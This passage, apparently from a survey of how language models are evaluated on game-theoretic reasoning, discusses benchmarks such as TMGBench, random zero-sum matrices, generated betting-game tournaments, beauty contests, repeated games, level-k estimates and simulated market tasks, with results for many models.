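| Change | Example | Answer from recall | Answer from calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh payoffs | A suspect who confesses loses 3 points, because the gang punishes informers | Confess | Refuse |
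| No names | Actions X and Y, with no police or prison | Unclear, with nothing familiar to go by | The action that matches confessing |
| Reordered actions | Refusing comes first in the prompt | Possibly whatever is now in the usual place | Confess, wherever it stands |
| New story | Two shops decide whether to cut prices | Depends on how familiar the story is | The action that matches confessing |

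With the gang's punishment, the payoff for confessing is 2 − 3 = −1 if the other suspect confesses and 4 − 3 = 1 if the other refuses. Refusing still gives 0 and 3, so it is now better in both cases. If a model still confesses, it has probably recalled the standard solution. A model that refuses may do so in every version without calculating anything, so the tester needs to run the original game as well.

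The other three changes keep the solution the same and are weaker checks for recall. A model may still recognize the original problem and recall its answer. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to recall, for example because a new story is harder to read than a table.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that models generally handle well-known games by recall, reassembling solutions from textbooks and papers, and that they have to compute only when a game is new, which is when their limits show. Evidence from two simple games goes partly against this. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had models play tic-tac-toe and Nim under disguised rules, and checked whether summaries of their reasoning named the game. In one disguise, Gemini 3.1 FL named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of the summaries but still played almost perfectly.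 When a story hid the rules, it named the game even less often, but its play declined much less than its naming rate. A model can recognise a game without naming it, so a quarter is a minimum for how often it recognised tic-tac-toe in the first disguise. Still, if good play depended on recognition, the two should have fallen together.

Reordering is the easiest of the four changes to make, and Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, shows how to do it thoroughly. He used a version of matching pennies, in which the row player wants to match the column player's choice and the column player wants to avoid a match. For each set of payoffs he wrote twelve prompts, one for each combination of three pairs of letters as names for the actions, two ways of assigning the letters, and two orders. He tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

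When the two matching prizes are equal, the equilibrium is to choose each action half the time. All six models came close to that as the row player when they reasoned before answering. But they did so by picking whichever action came first in the prompt in at least 96% of replies, which looked like equilibrium mixing when replies from both orders were pooled. A tester who used only one order would have seen the models choose the same action almost every time.

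Foster's game can also test for recall if the payoffs are new. He raised the row player's prize for one of the matches to *k* times the base prize. If the column player chooses Left with probability *q*, the row player expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom, in units of the base prize. These are equal when *q* = 1/*k*. In ordinary matching pennies the answer is always one half, so a model that gives 1/4 when *k* is 4 and 1/8 when *k* is 8 has evidently used the payoffs.

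Foster read a random sample of replies to these two versions. In every sampled reply, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities, then gave reasons for picking a single action. Claude Haiku 5.5 did the same in the column player's role. These models could calculate a mixed strategy but didn't carry it out, so they would score much higher on a test that asks for probabilities than on one that records their choices.

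### All 144 types of two-by-two game

Early studies relied on a handful of famous games. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers every type of 2×2 game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the two rows or the two columns doesn't change the game, so each type appears four times, leaving 144 types, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

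The model has to name every cell of the payoff matrix that is a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions, or reply that there is none. Of the 144 types, 108 have one such cell, 18 have two, and 18 have none. Naming one cell at random gives the right answer for a quarter of the 108, or 18.75% of the test. A short program gets everything right by checking, for each of the four cells, whether either player would gain by switching.

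Wang and colleagues compared immediate answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning, and by 2025 they had added the first reasoning models.

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 99% | 98% |
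| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 99% |

GPT-4o mini did slightly worse than random guessing when it had to answer immediately, but got three-quarters of the games right when it could write out its working. The last three models reason regardless of the instruction, so it made no difference to them. When the games were presented as bare numbers, the best of these models had an almost perfect score by early 2025.

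A score of 99% shows that a model can check best responses, but not that it could find a mixed strategy like the 3/7 one in the election game. The 18 types with no equilibrium in fixed actions do have one in mixed strategies, but the model only has to reply that no cell qualifies.

To test whether presenting games as stories affects accuracy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five stories for each type of game, on topics such as business, law and transport, and people checked them. o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 all did worse on the stories than on bare numbers. On games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% with bare numbers to less than a quarter of that with stories.

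Recall may not explain these losses. The stories replace the numbers with situations and rewards, so the model first has to work out how each character ranks the outcomes. A mistake at that stage gives the wrong equilibrium even if the later reasoning is sound. A tester can check for such mistakes by asking the model to write down the payoff matrix before solving the game, and marking the two steps separately.

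The test also revealed a bias. Many of the 144 types come in mirror-image pairs that differ only in which player has which payoffs, so a model's answers should be mirror images too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini departed from this symmetry most clearly in games with no equilibrium in fixed actions. In one group of these games, they tended to name the upper-right and lower-left cells. The reflection leaves those two cells in place, so the models should have made the same mistake in the mirror-image group, but there they tended to name the upper-left and lower-right cells. The pattern mostly remained when Wang and colleagues swapped the order in which the prompt discussed the two players, and they did not find the cause.

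A hint in the prompt could raise or lower accuracy. Prompting GPT-4o mini to reason from the other player's point of view raised its accuracy on games with one equilibrium from 72% to almost 100%. The same hint lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on games with no equilibrium from 86% to 68%.

Wang and colleagues also set several story games at once and gave credit only if the model solved all of them. Scores fell as the number of games rose from three to ten, but some fall is unavoidable under this rule. A model that solves 93% of single games would solve all ten only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), even if the extra games didn't distract it. A tester would have to compare the result with that figure to show that setting more games at once makes each one harder.

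### Random matrices without names

In May 2026, Nie and colleagues removed names, stories and familiar payoffs together. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, zero-sum matrices filled with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, and asked for both players' probabilities. They used 50 games of each size, drew four replies per game at a temperature of 0.7, and judged the best one against the exploitability pass mark of 0.10.

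| Player | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Uniform mixing | 18% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Safest fixed action | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| The same, first reply only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on exploitability alone | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

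The untrained model solved 17 of the fifty 2×2 games and uniform mixing solved 9, but part of that lead may come from the model having four attempts at each game. The model compares worse with the safest fixed action, which solved 36 of the games. The model failed all four attempts on at least 19 of those 36, so it wasn't applying that rule.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the model's skill at named games is recall. They state that it was perfect on textbook games, but they give no breakdown of those results, and the two tasks differ in more than familiarity. Many textbook games have a fixed action as their solution, while about a third of random 2×2 zero-sum games require mixing between actions. For the random games, the prompt also required a list of probabilities in JSON, a strict data format, and allowed nothing else in the reply, so the model seems to have had no room to write out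 its working. In TMGBench, allowing room for working was enough to raise Gemma 3's score from 21% to 86%. The low scores are real, but a good part of the drop may come from having to answer at once. Testing named games in the same format, and random games with room for working, would show how much of the skill is recall.

Three solved examples cut the number of 2×2 games the model solved here from 17 to 5, although such examples usually help. Nie and colleagues think the model matched the new game to the examples instead of learning the method. That is plausible, but they would need to show that the model's wrong answers resembled the example solutions.

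Training helped a great deal. After training only on 2×2 and 3×3 games paired with correct solutions, one version of the model solved 61% of 5×5 games. Another version never saw a solution and was told only how exploitable its answers were. Across three training runs, it solved 58%, 40% and 14% of 5×5 games, an average of 37%, so a single run would not have been enough to judge the method.

There is decent evidence that the trained models had learned to calculate. Nie and colleagues enlarged 3×3 games to 12×12 by adding actions that are worse than the original ones, so a sensible player can ignore them. The equilibrium stays the same, but the model has to identify which actions matter. The model trained on solutions solved 95% of these games but only 1% of ordinary 12×12 games. It solved 6% when the added payoffs were random and the new actions did matter, so it had not just looked for a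 small familiar block in the corner. However, the extra actions were easy to spot because every payoff in an added row was lower than any in the original game.

Nie and colleagues also shuffled the rows and columns, and added constants to the payoffs or multiplied the payoffs by constants. These changes should not affect the quality of an answer. The trained model's average score changed by 0.02 to 0.05, which they treat as close to zero. But 0.05 is half the pass mark of 0.10, so some games could pass in one version and fail in another.

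Qwen3-32B, a larger model, solved about 1% of the games, although a model of that name scored 99% on TMGBench. The 1% score is misleading because only 8% of the model's replies were in the required format. If each of four replies has an 8% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.92⁴, or 28%, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would have failed most of the games at that rate. Nie and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a measure of reasoning.

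A single success rate also doesn't show whether a model failed to write a valid answer or wrote a valid answer with a poor strategy. When Nie and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on games of up to 5×5, it solved more 7×7 games than before but could no longer write a valid answer for a 12×12 game. When they taught it to write out its working, 93% of its 12×12 answers were valid, but it solved only 4% of the games.

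These results can't be generalized to the strongest models. The study is mostly about one small open model, and Nie and colleagues say that it doesn't establish a general law. Larger models do much better on unfamiliar games. In the newly generated betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, 99% of GPT-6 Astra's actions were ones that an equilibrium player could also have chosen. To find out how much a frontier model relies on recall, a tester has to give it the random matrices, with room to work through them and an answer format it can produce.

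## Testing by play against opponents

A tester can work out the answer to a written problem in advance, but often cannot do so for a longer game, because whether a move is good may depend on what the opponent does later. The tester can instead let the model play and record what it wins. Play tests planning, bluffing and the use of hidden information, which are hard to fit into a written question, but every result depends on the opponent as well as the model, and usually on luck too.

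### Setting up the matches

The opponent can be a program that moves at random, a search program, another model, an equilibrium strategy or a person. A random opponent needs little compute and is the same in every study, but a model can beat it just by avoiding blunders. Other models improve over time, which keeps the test difficult, but the scores are only relative to the models that took part. Scores against an equilibrium strategy don't depend on which other models took part, but somebody has to solve the game first.

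The number of matches matters because results depend on chance, both in the cards or dice and in the model's replies. If two equally good players play 50 matches with no draws, the standard error of each player's win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or 7.1 percentage points, and a given player has a 10% chance of winning at least 30. Halving the standard error takes 200 matches.

Many games also favour one seat. A tester can correct for this by having the models swap seats and averaging the results. Suppose moving first is worth 2 chips and model A is 1 chip better than model B. A finishes 3 chips ahead when it moves first and 1 chip behind when it moves second, so its average lead is 1 chip, which is the difference in skill. If the tester also deals each seat the same cards in both games, each model gets the stronger hand once, which removes much of the luck.

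Models sometimes make illegal moves. The tester can count this as a loss, discard the match or substitute a random legal move. If it counts as a loss, the score reflects both strategy and the ability to follow a format. Discarding matches can inflate the score of a model that makes illegal moves mainly in difficult positions. Substituting a random legal move lets the match continue and has little effect on the results if it is rare, so the tester should report how often it was done.

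The last choice is between counting wins and counting the margin. A player who wins 1 chip in nine deals out of ten and loses 12 in the tenth has a win rate of 90% but loses 0.3 chips per deal on average. The prompt should state which of the two the model is supposed to maximise. The choice affects rankings as well. Shadarevian and colleagues told their models to maximise chips and rated them by margin. When they rated the same models by wins, the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.77. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.)

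### Early tests with random opponents

*GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with several open models, on ten well-known games, including tic-tac-toe, Nim and a simple form of poker. Each pairing played 50 valid matches, with each side moving first in half of them. A model's score is its points minus its opponent's, divided by their combined points. A model with 30 wins, 10 draws and 10 losses has 35 points to its opponent's 15, so it scores (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4.

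In the four games without chance or hidden information, all the models did much better than a random player. But they scored about −1 against a search program that simulated 1,000 continuations, which is a very bad result for tic-tac-toe because a player who makes no mistakes can always draw. In most of the games with chance or hidden information, the models scored near 0 against conventional programs, and GPT-4 beat the search program at poker. Duan and colleagues conclude that the models were competitive in such games. But luck narrows the gap in scores between good and bad players, so a score near 0 is weaker evidence of skill in these games than it would be in Nim.

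They also read 157 of GPT-4's turns to see what went wrong. The most common error, at 45%, was a reasonable plan followed by a move that didn't fit it. In 33% of cases GPT-4 missed an immediate win or loss.

Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GameBench*, chose nine obscure games for which they knew of no published strategy guides. They tested the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 against each other, a random player and people. Their ratings β come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which player *i* beats player *j* with probability

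exp(β*ᵢ*)/(exp(β*ᵢ*) + exp(β*ⱼ*)).

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| People | 1.76 |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step-by-step reasoning | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, with a planning method | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.48 |
| Random moves | −0.50 |
| GPT-4 | −0.89 |

By this formula, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning had a 40% chance of beating the random player. Its average score was lower than the random player's in six of the nine games, so one bad game does not fully explain this result. Costarelli and colleagues attribute it mostly to GPT-4 losing every match of Sea Battle, but in their score table GPT-4 averaged 0.20 in that game and 0 in another, Air, Land, Sea. The human rating is uncertain because people played only a few matches.

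These results are now out of date. By 2026 Gemini 3.1 FL played tic-tac-toe almost perfectly even under disguised rules, and testing a leading model against a random opponent would provide little information about it.

### A generator of new games

A fixed set of games eventually becomes too easy, or its solutions end up in training text. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates two-player betting games. It varies the deck, the hands, the order of betting, the scoring and the extra rounds, such as auctions or a chance to look at an opponent's card.

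One game uses the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits, and each player holds three of these eight cards. Both players start with 10 chips and put 3 into the pot. There are up to two rounds of betting, and between them a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of losing a chip. If either player then holds a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, which can move more chips. The higher total of card values wins, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and every king subtracts 3. A king is therefore worth 13 − 3 = 10, the same as a ten, so a model that values cards as in poker will overvalue it.

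The program rejects games that are too long or lopsided, such as those in which one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals under random play. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 that differed as much as possible from one another. They measured each game's complexity in five ways, using only simple simulated players so that the language models' results could not influence the measures.

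| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations the players meet in 3,000 random deals |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between two moves depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much that comparison changes from one opponent to another |
| Private information | How much a search program gains by taking its own cards into account |
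| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing a move close to the best one |

Temporal contingency is meant to measure the need to plan, but Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that it also measures other things. A one-move bet on a hidden coin would get the highest possible value, although it requires no planning.

### The tournament

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and no information about who the opponent was. Two models played each deal twice with the seats swapped, up to 20 times per game. There were 40,412 matches in total. If a program could not extract a legal move from a reply, it substituted a random one. This happened in at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

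The rating formula is

*y* = α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ* + ε,

where *y* is the chips that model *i* gains minus the chips that model *j* gains, the α's are the two ratings, and ε is luck. The fit chooses the ratings that best explain all the margins, with the condition that they add up to zero. For example, GPT-6 Astra's rating is 0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B's is −2.56, so the predicted margin is 3.28. The actual average was 3.20. A player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6, because the opponent loses 3, so Astra took about 1.6 chips from Llama per deal.

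| Model | Rating, all 50 games | 95% interval | Rating, eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | +1.10 |
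| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 |

The order of the top four is uncertain. The September models have wide intervals because each met only three to five opponents.

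The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips on all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. The gap between Astra and Qwen 3.5 also grows, from 1.27 to 2.74, so Llama isn't the only reason. Shadarevian and colleagues chose the weights in their difficulty score to bring out differences between models, so the wider gap on "hard" games is partly true by construction. But when they instead picked the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, without using any results, the gap was still 5.2. The hard games also have larger stakes. In raw chips, the gap on them is 1.7 times as wide as on all 50 games, but this falls to 1.35 times after adjusting for the spread of payoffs under random play, and to 1.12 times when the unit is the spread of the actual margins. The models do seem to differ more on hard games, but the increase is much smaller than it is in raw chips.

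A tester with a small budget can learn a fair amount from fewer games. Rankings from five randomly chosen games had a median rank correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking, though 5% of such selections gave a correlation of 0.68 or less. With 25 games, the median was 0.97.

Generated rulebooks need checking, since 34 of the 50 left out or misstated some detail, such as when a player pays a hidden cost. No model moved by more than one rank in reruns with corrected text, probably because both players had read the same faulty rules.

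### Near-perfect play without randomising

Shadarevian and colleagues ran 1,080 matches against equilibrium play in the 27 games they could solve. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

They also calculated the regret of individual moves in 24 of those games. Regret is the number of chips a move loses compared with the best move, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra made zero-regret moves 99.1% of the time. The rate for the frontier models as a group fell from 98% on the easiest third of games to 93% on the hardest, and the rate for the weakest group fell from 89% to 69%. Zero-regret moves can be easy to find, as the weakest group's 89% shows, so a score for random play on the same decisions would have made these percentages easier to judge. The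 rates for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the others were too large to score.

A model can have almost no regret and still fail to randomise. As in the election game, the actions that an equilibrium player mixes have equal expected payoffs, so always choosing the same one also gives zero regret. Repeating one action lowers the model's payoff only if an opponent can predict it and adjust.

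To test mixing directly, Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a mix of actions. Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these points. They then estimated the share of each model's choices that would have to change to match the equilibrium mix, allowing for sampling error. This share was 0.39 for Llama, 0.19 for Astra and 0.07 for GPT-5.4, so the top-rated model was not the best at mixing. The interval for GPT-5.4 reached zero.

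The models' failure to mix their actions correctly exposed them to only small losses in these games. If a model otherwise played the equilibrium, an opponent who knew how it played where the equilibrium requires mixing could gain 0.02 chips per deal from Astra, 0.06 from the top group on average and 0.13 from the weakest. The total loss could be larger because the models also depart from equilibrium elsewhere. In the election game, the same failure can lose a model two million voters a round.

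A model may fail to randomize because it doesn't infer that it should, or because it can't produce random choices. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated these causes by supplying the randomness. In his game, each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7 and secretly picks one for each race, using each horse once. The faster horse wins a point. If a player always starts with the fastest horse and works down, an opponent can lose the first race with the slowest horse and win the other six. Against a random order, every order does equally well on average, so random choice by both players is an equilibrium. Before each race, the program gave the model a randomly drawn horse, which it could use or ignore.

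Yang tested five models from 2025. Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the offer of a random draw, whatever the prompt said. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it much more against each other when the prompt told them that random choice was the equilibrium. Against weaker models they tended to choose for themselves, which makes sense if the weaker model is predictable. Because the prompt gave them the answer, the result shows only that these models could act on advice to randomise, and each pair played only ten tournaments. In Foster's matching game, the Claude, Gemma and Qwen models worked out the right probabilities and then argued for a single action, so offering them a random draw would be a useful next test.

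### More thinking, known opponents and new games

To see whether longer reasoning helps, Shadarevian and colleagues had four models play the same deals at low and high reasoning effort. All four earned more at high effort, by 0.53 chips per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for GPT-5.4 and 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games.

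Knowing the opponent's strategy had a clearer effect. Three models wrote complete strategies for 20 games, and a program then played those strategies. When the prompt disclosed the opponent's strategy, the models did 0.72 chips per game better than on the same deals without it. In five solved games, scored from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 0.53. The scores above 1 are due to sampling error. The two stronger models could evidently find a best response when told the opponent's strategy.

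The models seem much worse at working this out for themselves. Another model graded the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves. Reasoning about one's own cards was associated with larger winnings in games where private information mattered, as was planning ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with larger winnings, even in games with high opponent dependence. A single deal offers little evidence about an opponent, so the lack of association could reflect a limit of the test as much as of the models.

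The ranking carried over well to other games. Shadarevian and colleagues built three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market and a contract negotiation, and ten of the models played them. The rank correlation with the original betting ratings was between 0.66 and 0.88 for individual games and 0.95 for all six together. General ability doesn't seem to explain this. Ratings from LMArena, a leaderboard based on chat, had a correlation of 0.72 with results in the six games, and the betting ratings still predicted those results after adjustment for the LMArena ratings. But with only ten models, the adjusted correlation of 0.90 has an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. Games that resembled poker reproduced the ranking no better than the others, which is some evidence against recall.

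All these games have two players, and the betting games last a single deal. They don't test alliances, reputation or learning about an opponent from one deal to the next. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether the best models would beat good human players.

### Guessing how far others will reason

In guess-the-number games, playing the equilibrium can be a mistake. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction, often two-thirds, of the average. Economists call this game a beauty contest, after a competition in which entrants predicted which faces most others would find attractive.

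*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the standard predictions for a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A player who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and picks about 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and the next step of this reasoning gives 15. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, but 0 is a good choice only if the other players also reason that far.

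In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on sixteen versions of the game, collecting 50 replies from each model per version. According to Dolan's (2026) report *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, people averaged 36.73 in an earlier experiment with the two-thirds rule. The models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. On the scale above, 36.73 is less than one step of reasoning, 22.24 is two steps and 2.80 is about seven.

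When the target is two-thirds of the average and people average 36.73, the target is about 24.5. A guess of 22.24 misses it by 2.2 and would often win. A guess of 2.80 misses by 21.7, more than the average human guess, which misses by 12.2. The model closest to equilibrium would therefore do worst, because its guess would be right only if people reasoned further than they do. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, so the target was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess of 12.72 was within 1 of it, and Llama 4 Maverick's 2.00 was again too low.

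The models could imitate less reflective players to some extent, since their guesses rose when the prompt told them to act as a person with a low score for cognitive reflection. Their low guesses may therefore come from a wrong assumption about the opponents, so a prompt should state whether the opponents are people, models or copies of the same model. People may also change their guesses depending on the opponent. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with a £3 prize in which people expected LLM opponents to be rational and cooperative.

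With only two players, the lower guess wins, because two-thirds of the average lies below the midpoint between the two guesses. Choosing 0 therefore never loses. The five models picked low numbers, but Alekseenko and colleagues found no reply that correctly explained why 0 is safe. A test that recorded only the numbers would have missed this, although a player can choose well without giving the best explanation.

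Among Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the smaller ones often guessed as high as people or higher, and the largest guessed much closer to 0. This effect of size may help explain why *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports the opposite result, that model agents reasoned zero to one steps ahead, fewer than people did in earlier experiments. Those agents did move towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly.

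The natural way to measure how well a model anticipates people is to count how often it wins against human guesses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) does this with records of people playing the two-thirds game over several rounds.

### Repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated games, where players can see how their opponent has behaved, unlike in single deals. The right strategy depends heavily on the opponent. For example, in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, a player might face tit-for-tat, a program that starts by refusing to confess and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always refuses earns 3 points a round, or 30 in total, while one who always confesses earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the others, or 22. Against an opponent who always confesses, confessing every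 time is better, earning 20 points rather than 0 for always refusing.

Scores based on regret can favor the player who earned fewer points. Duan and colleagues had models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-3.5 Turbo and found lower regret for CodeLlama 34B than for GPT-4, because GPT-4 stayed silent more often. Suppose regret compares a player's result with the best reply to the opponent's actual moves. Against tit-for-tat, the player who earned 30 could have earned 40 by confessing every time if the opponent's moves had stayed the same, so its regret is 10. The player who earned 22 has a regret of zero. This measure doesn't account for how confessing changes the opponent's later moves, so total points against several kinds of opponent are a better test.

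Duan and colleagues also found that the players' combined results improved over the rounds when they could see the history. Even the models of 2023 and 2024 could make some use of it. (How far cooperation depends on the wording of the prompt is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

### Estimating how deeply a model reasons

Winnings can be a poor guide to reasoning even in a single round. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, give an example with these payoffs, where the row player's comes first:

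| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | −8, −8 | 5, 0 |
| Row B | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player chooses its move by tossing a coin. The column player's best response is B, which earns 0.5 on average, compared with −1.5 for A. The row player then earns 3, six times as much as the column player, even though the column player has reasoned perfectly. This happens because the row player's random play makes A too risky, so the column player has to choose the safer move.

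Some researchers therefore estimate the depth of reasoning from the pattern of choices. A level-0 player chooses at random, and players at higher levels respond to those below them. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, applied this idea to 22 language models, which played 13 games 30 times each. They assume that a share e^(−τ)τ*ᵏ*/*k*! of choices comes from level *k*, so τ is the average level. A level-*k* player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(γ*kU*), where *U* is its expected payoff and γ adjusts for the game, so higher-level players are also less prone to random error. For each game, they choose the τ and γ that make the observed choices most likely.

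The leading models were o1-preview, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all early reasoning models, but none led in every game. In the basic zero-sum game, τ was 4.74 for o1-preview, 1.31 for o3-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1. In the basic cooperation game, it was 2.80, 3.55 and 3.55, respectively. Prompting models to reason step by step had mixed effects. In the zero-sum game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. With 30 plays per game, some of these differences may be noise.

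Estimates of τ have a ceiling. Six models have exactly the same τ of 4.225 in one game, probably because they all gave the best answer every time, which left no differences for the fit to measure.

Low estimates are harder to interpret. In the basic game of the group that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, o1-preview's τ is 0.143, which would mean that e^(−0.143), or 87%, of its choices were random. But confessing has the higher payoff at every level above 0, so the fitted model can never give refusal a probability above one half. If a language model refuses all 30 times, the best fit is τ = 0, the same as for a coin toss. The low estimate for o1-preview could therefore reflect cooperation instead of shallow reasoning, and the tester would have to look at the choices to tell which.

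Jia and colleagues also compared the models with people in one game and found that 17 models had higher estimates than people did. This is limited evidence of how models compare with people in general, because the models' estimates vary so much from game to game.

Model rankings also depend on the statistical assumptions used to estimate reasoning levels. Liu and colleagues estimated levels for six models from 2024 over 30 rounds of 15 games. When they assumed that each level responds only to the one just below, Llama 3.1 70B came first with an average level of 1.13, followed by GPT-4o at 1.10. When they assumed that each level responds to all those below, Llama dropped to third place at 0.75, while GPT-4o rose to 1.25. They conclude that letting a model discuss the game with an adviser beforehand makes its reasoning worse. This was true of five models, but DeepSeek-V3's estimate rose under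 both assumptions. Showing the models a full record of earlier rounds raised all six estimates under both assumptions.

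## Testing in simulated markets and negotiations

In the games described so far, the prompt stated the rules and payoffs. A manager who buys supplies or sets prices usually has to discover the payoffs by trial and error. To test whether a model can do this, test designers put it in a simulated market for many rounds. If the simulation is simple enough, they can calculate the best possible result and compare it with the model's.

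### Three tasks with hidden conditions

EconEvals has three tasks of this kind, each lasting 100 periods. In each period the model takes one action, such as submitting a purchase plan, and Fish and colleagues' program returns the result. Every period is a new conversation with the same instructions, so the model has to request the record of earlier periods and reread any notes it left itself. It has no calculator or programming tool, so its scores also depend on its arithmetic.

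In the supplies task, the model sees a budget and a menu of deals, such as $2 for two units of product A and three of product B. Products in the same category can replace each other, but workers need something from every category. The number of workers that a plan equips is

(*S*₁ × *S*₂ × … × *Sₖ*)^(1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of categories and each *S* is the total effectiveness of the units bought in one category. With two categories and totals of 4 and 9, the plan equips √36 = 6 workers. A plan that spends everything on one category equips nobody.

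The model isn't told how effective each product is. The only feedback is the number of workers equipped, or a notice that the plan is over budget. Buying a product alone reveals nothing, because the empty categories make the total zero, so the model has to change part of a working plan and see how the total changes. At the hardest level there are 100 products in ten categories, so testing them one at a time would use up all 100 periods. Only the best plan counts towards the score, so a failed experiment uses up one attempt but doesn't lower the score.

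In the scheduling task, the model receives feedback after each attempt in the form of blocking pairs (a worker and a task that would rather have each other). It gets one pair per attempt with ten workers and five with fifty. Suppose worker 1 has task 7, and the feedback lists worker 1 and task 4 as a blocking pair. Worker 1 must then prefer task 4 to task 7. If the model makes that match and the next feedback pairs worker 1 with task 10, the worker must rank the three tasks 10, 4, 7. A model that combines many such reports can work out much of the hidden preferences. Only the final assignment is scored, and the prompt states which attempt is the last. If six blocking pairs remain and a random assignment would have 30 on average, the score is 1 − 6/30 = 0.80.

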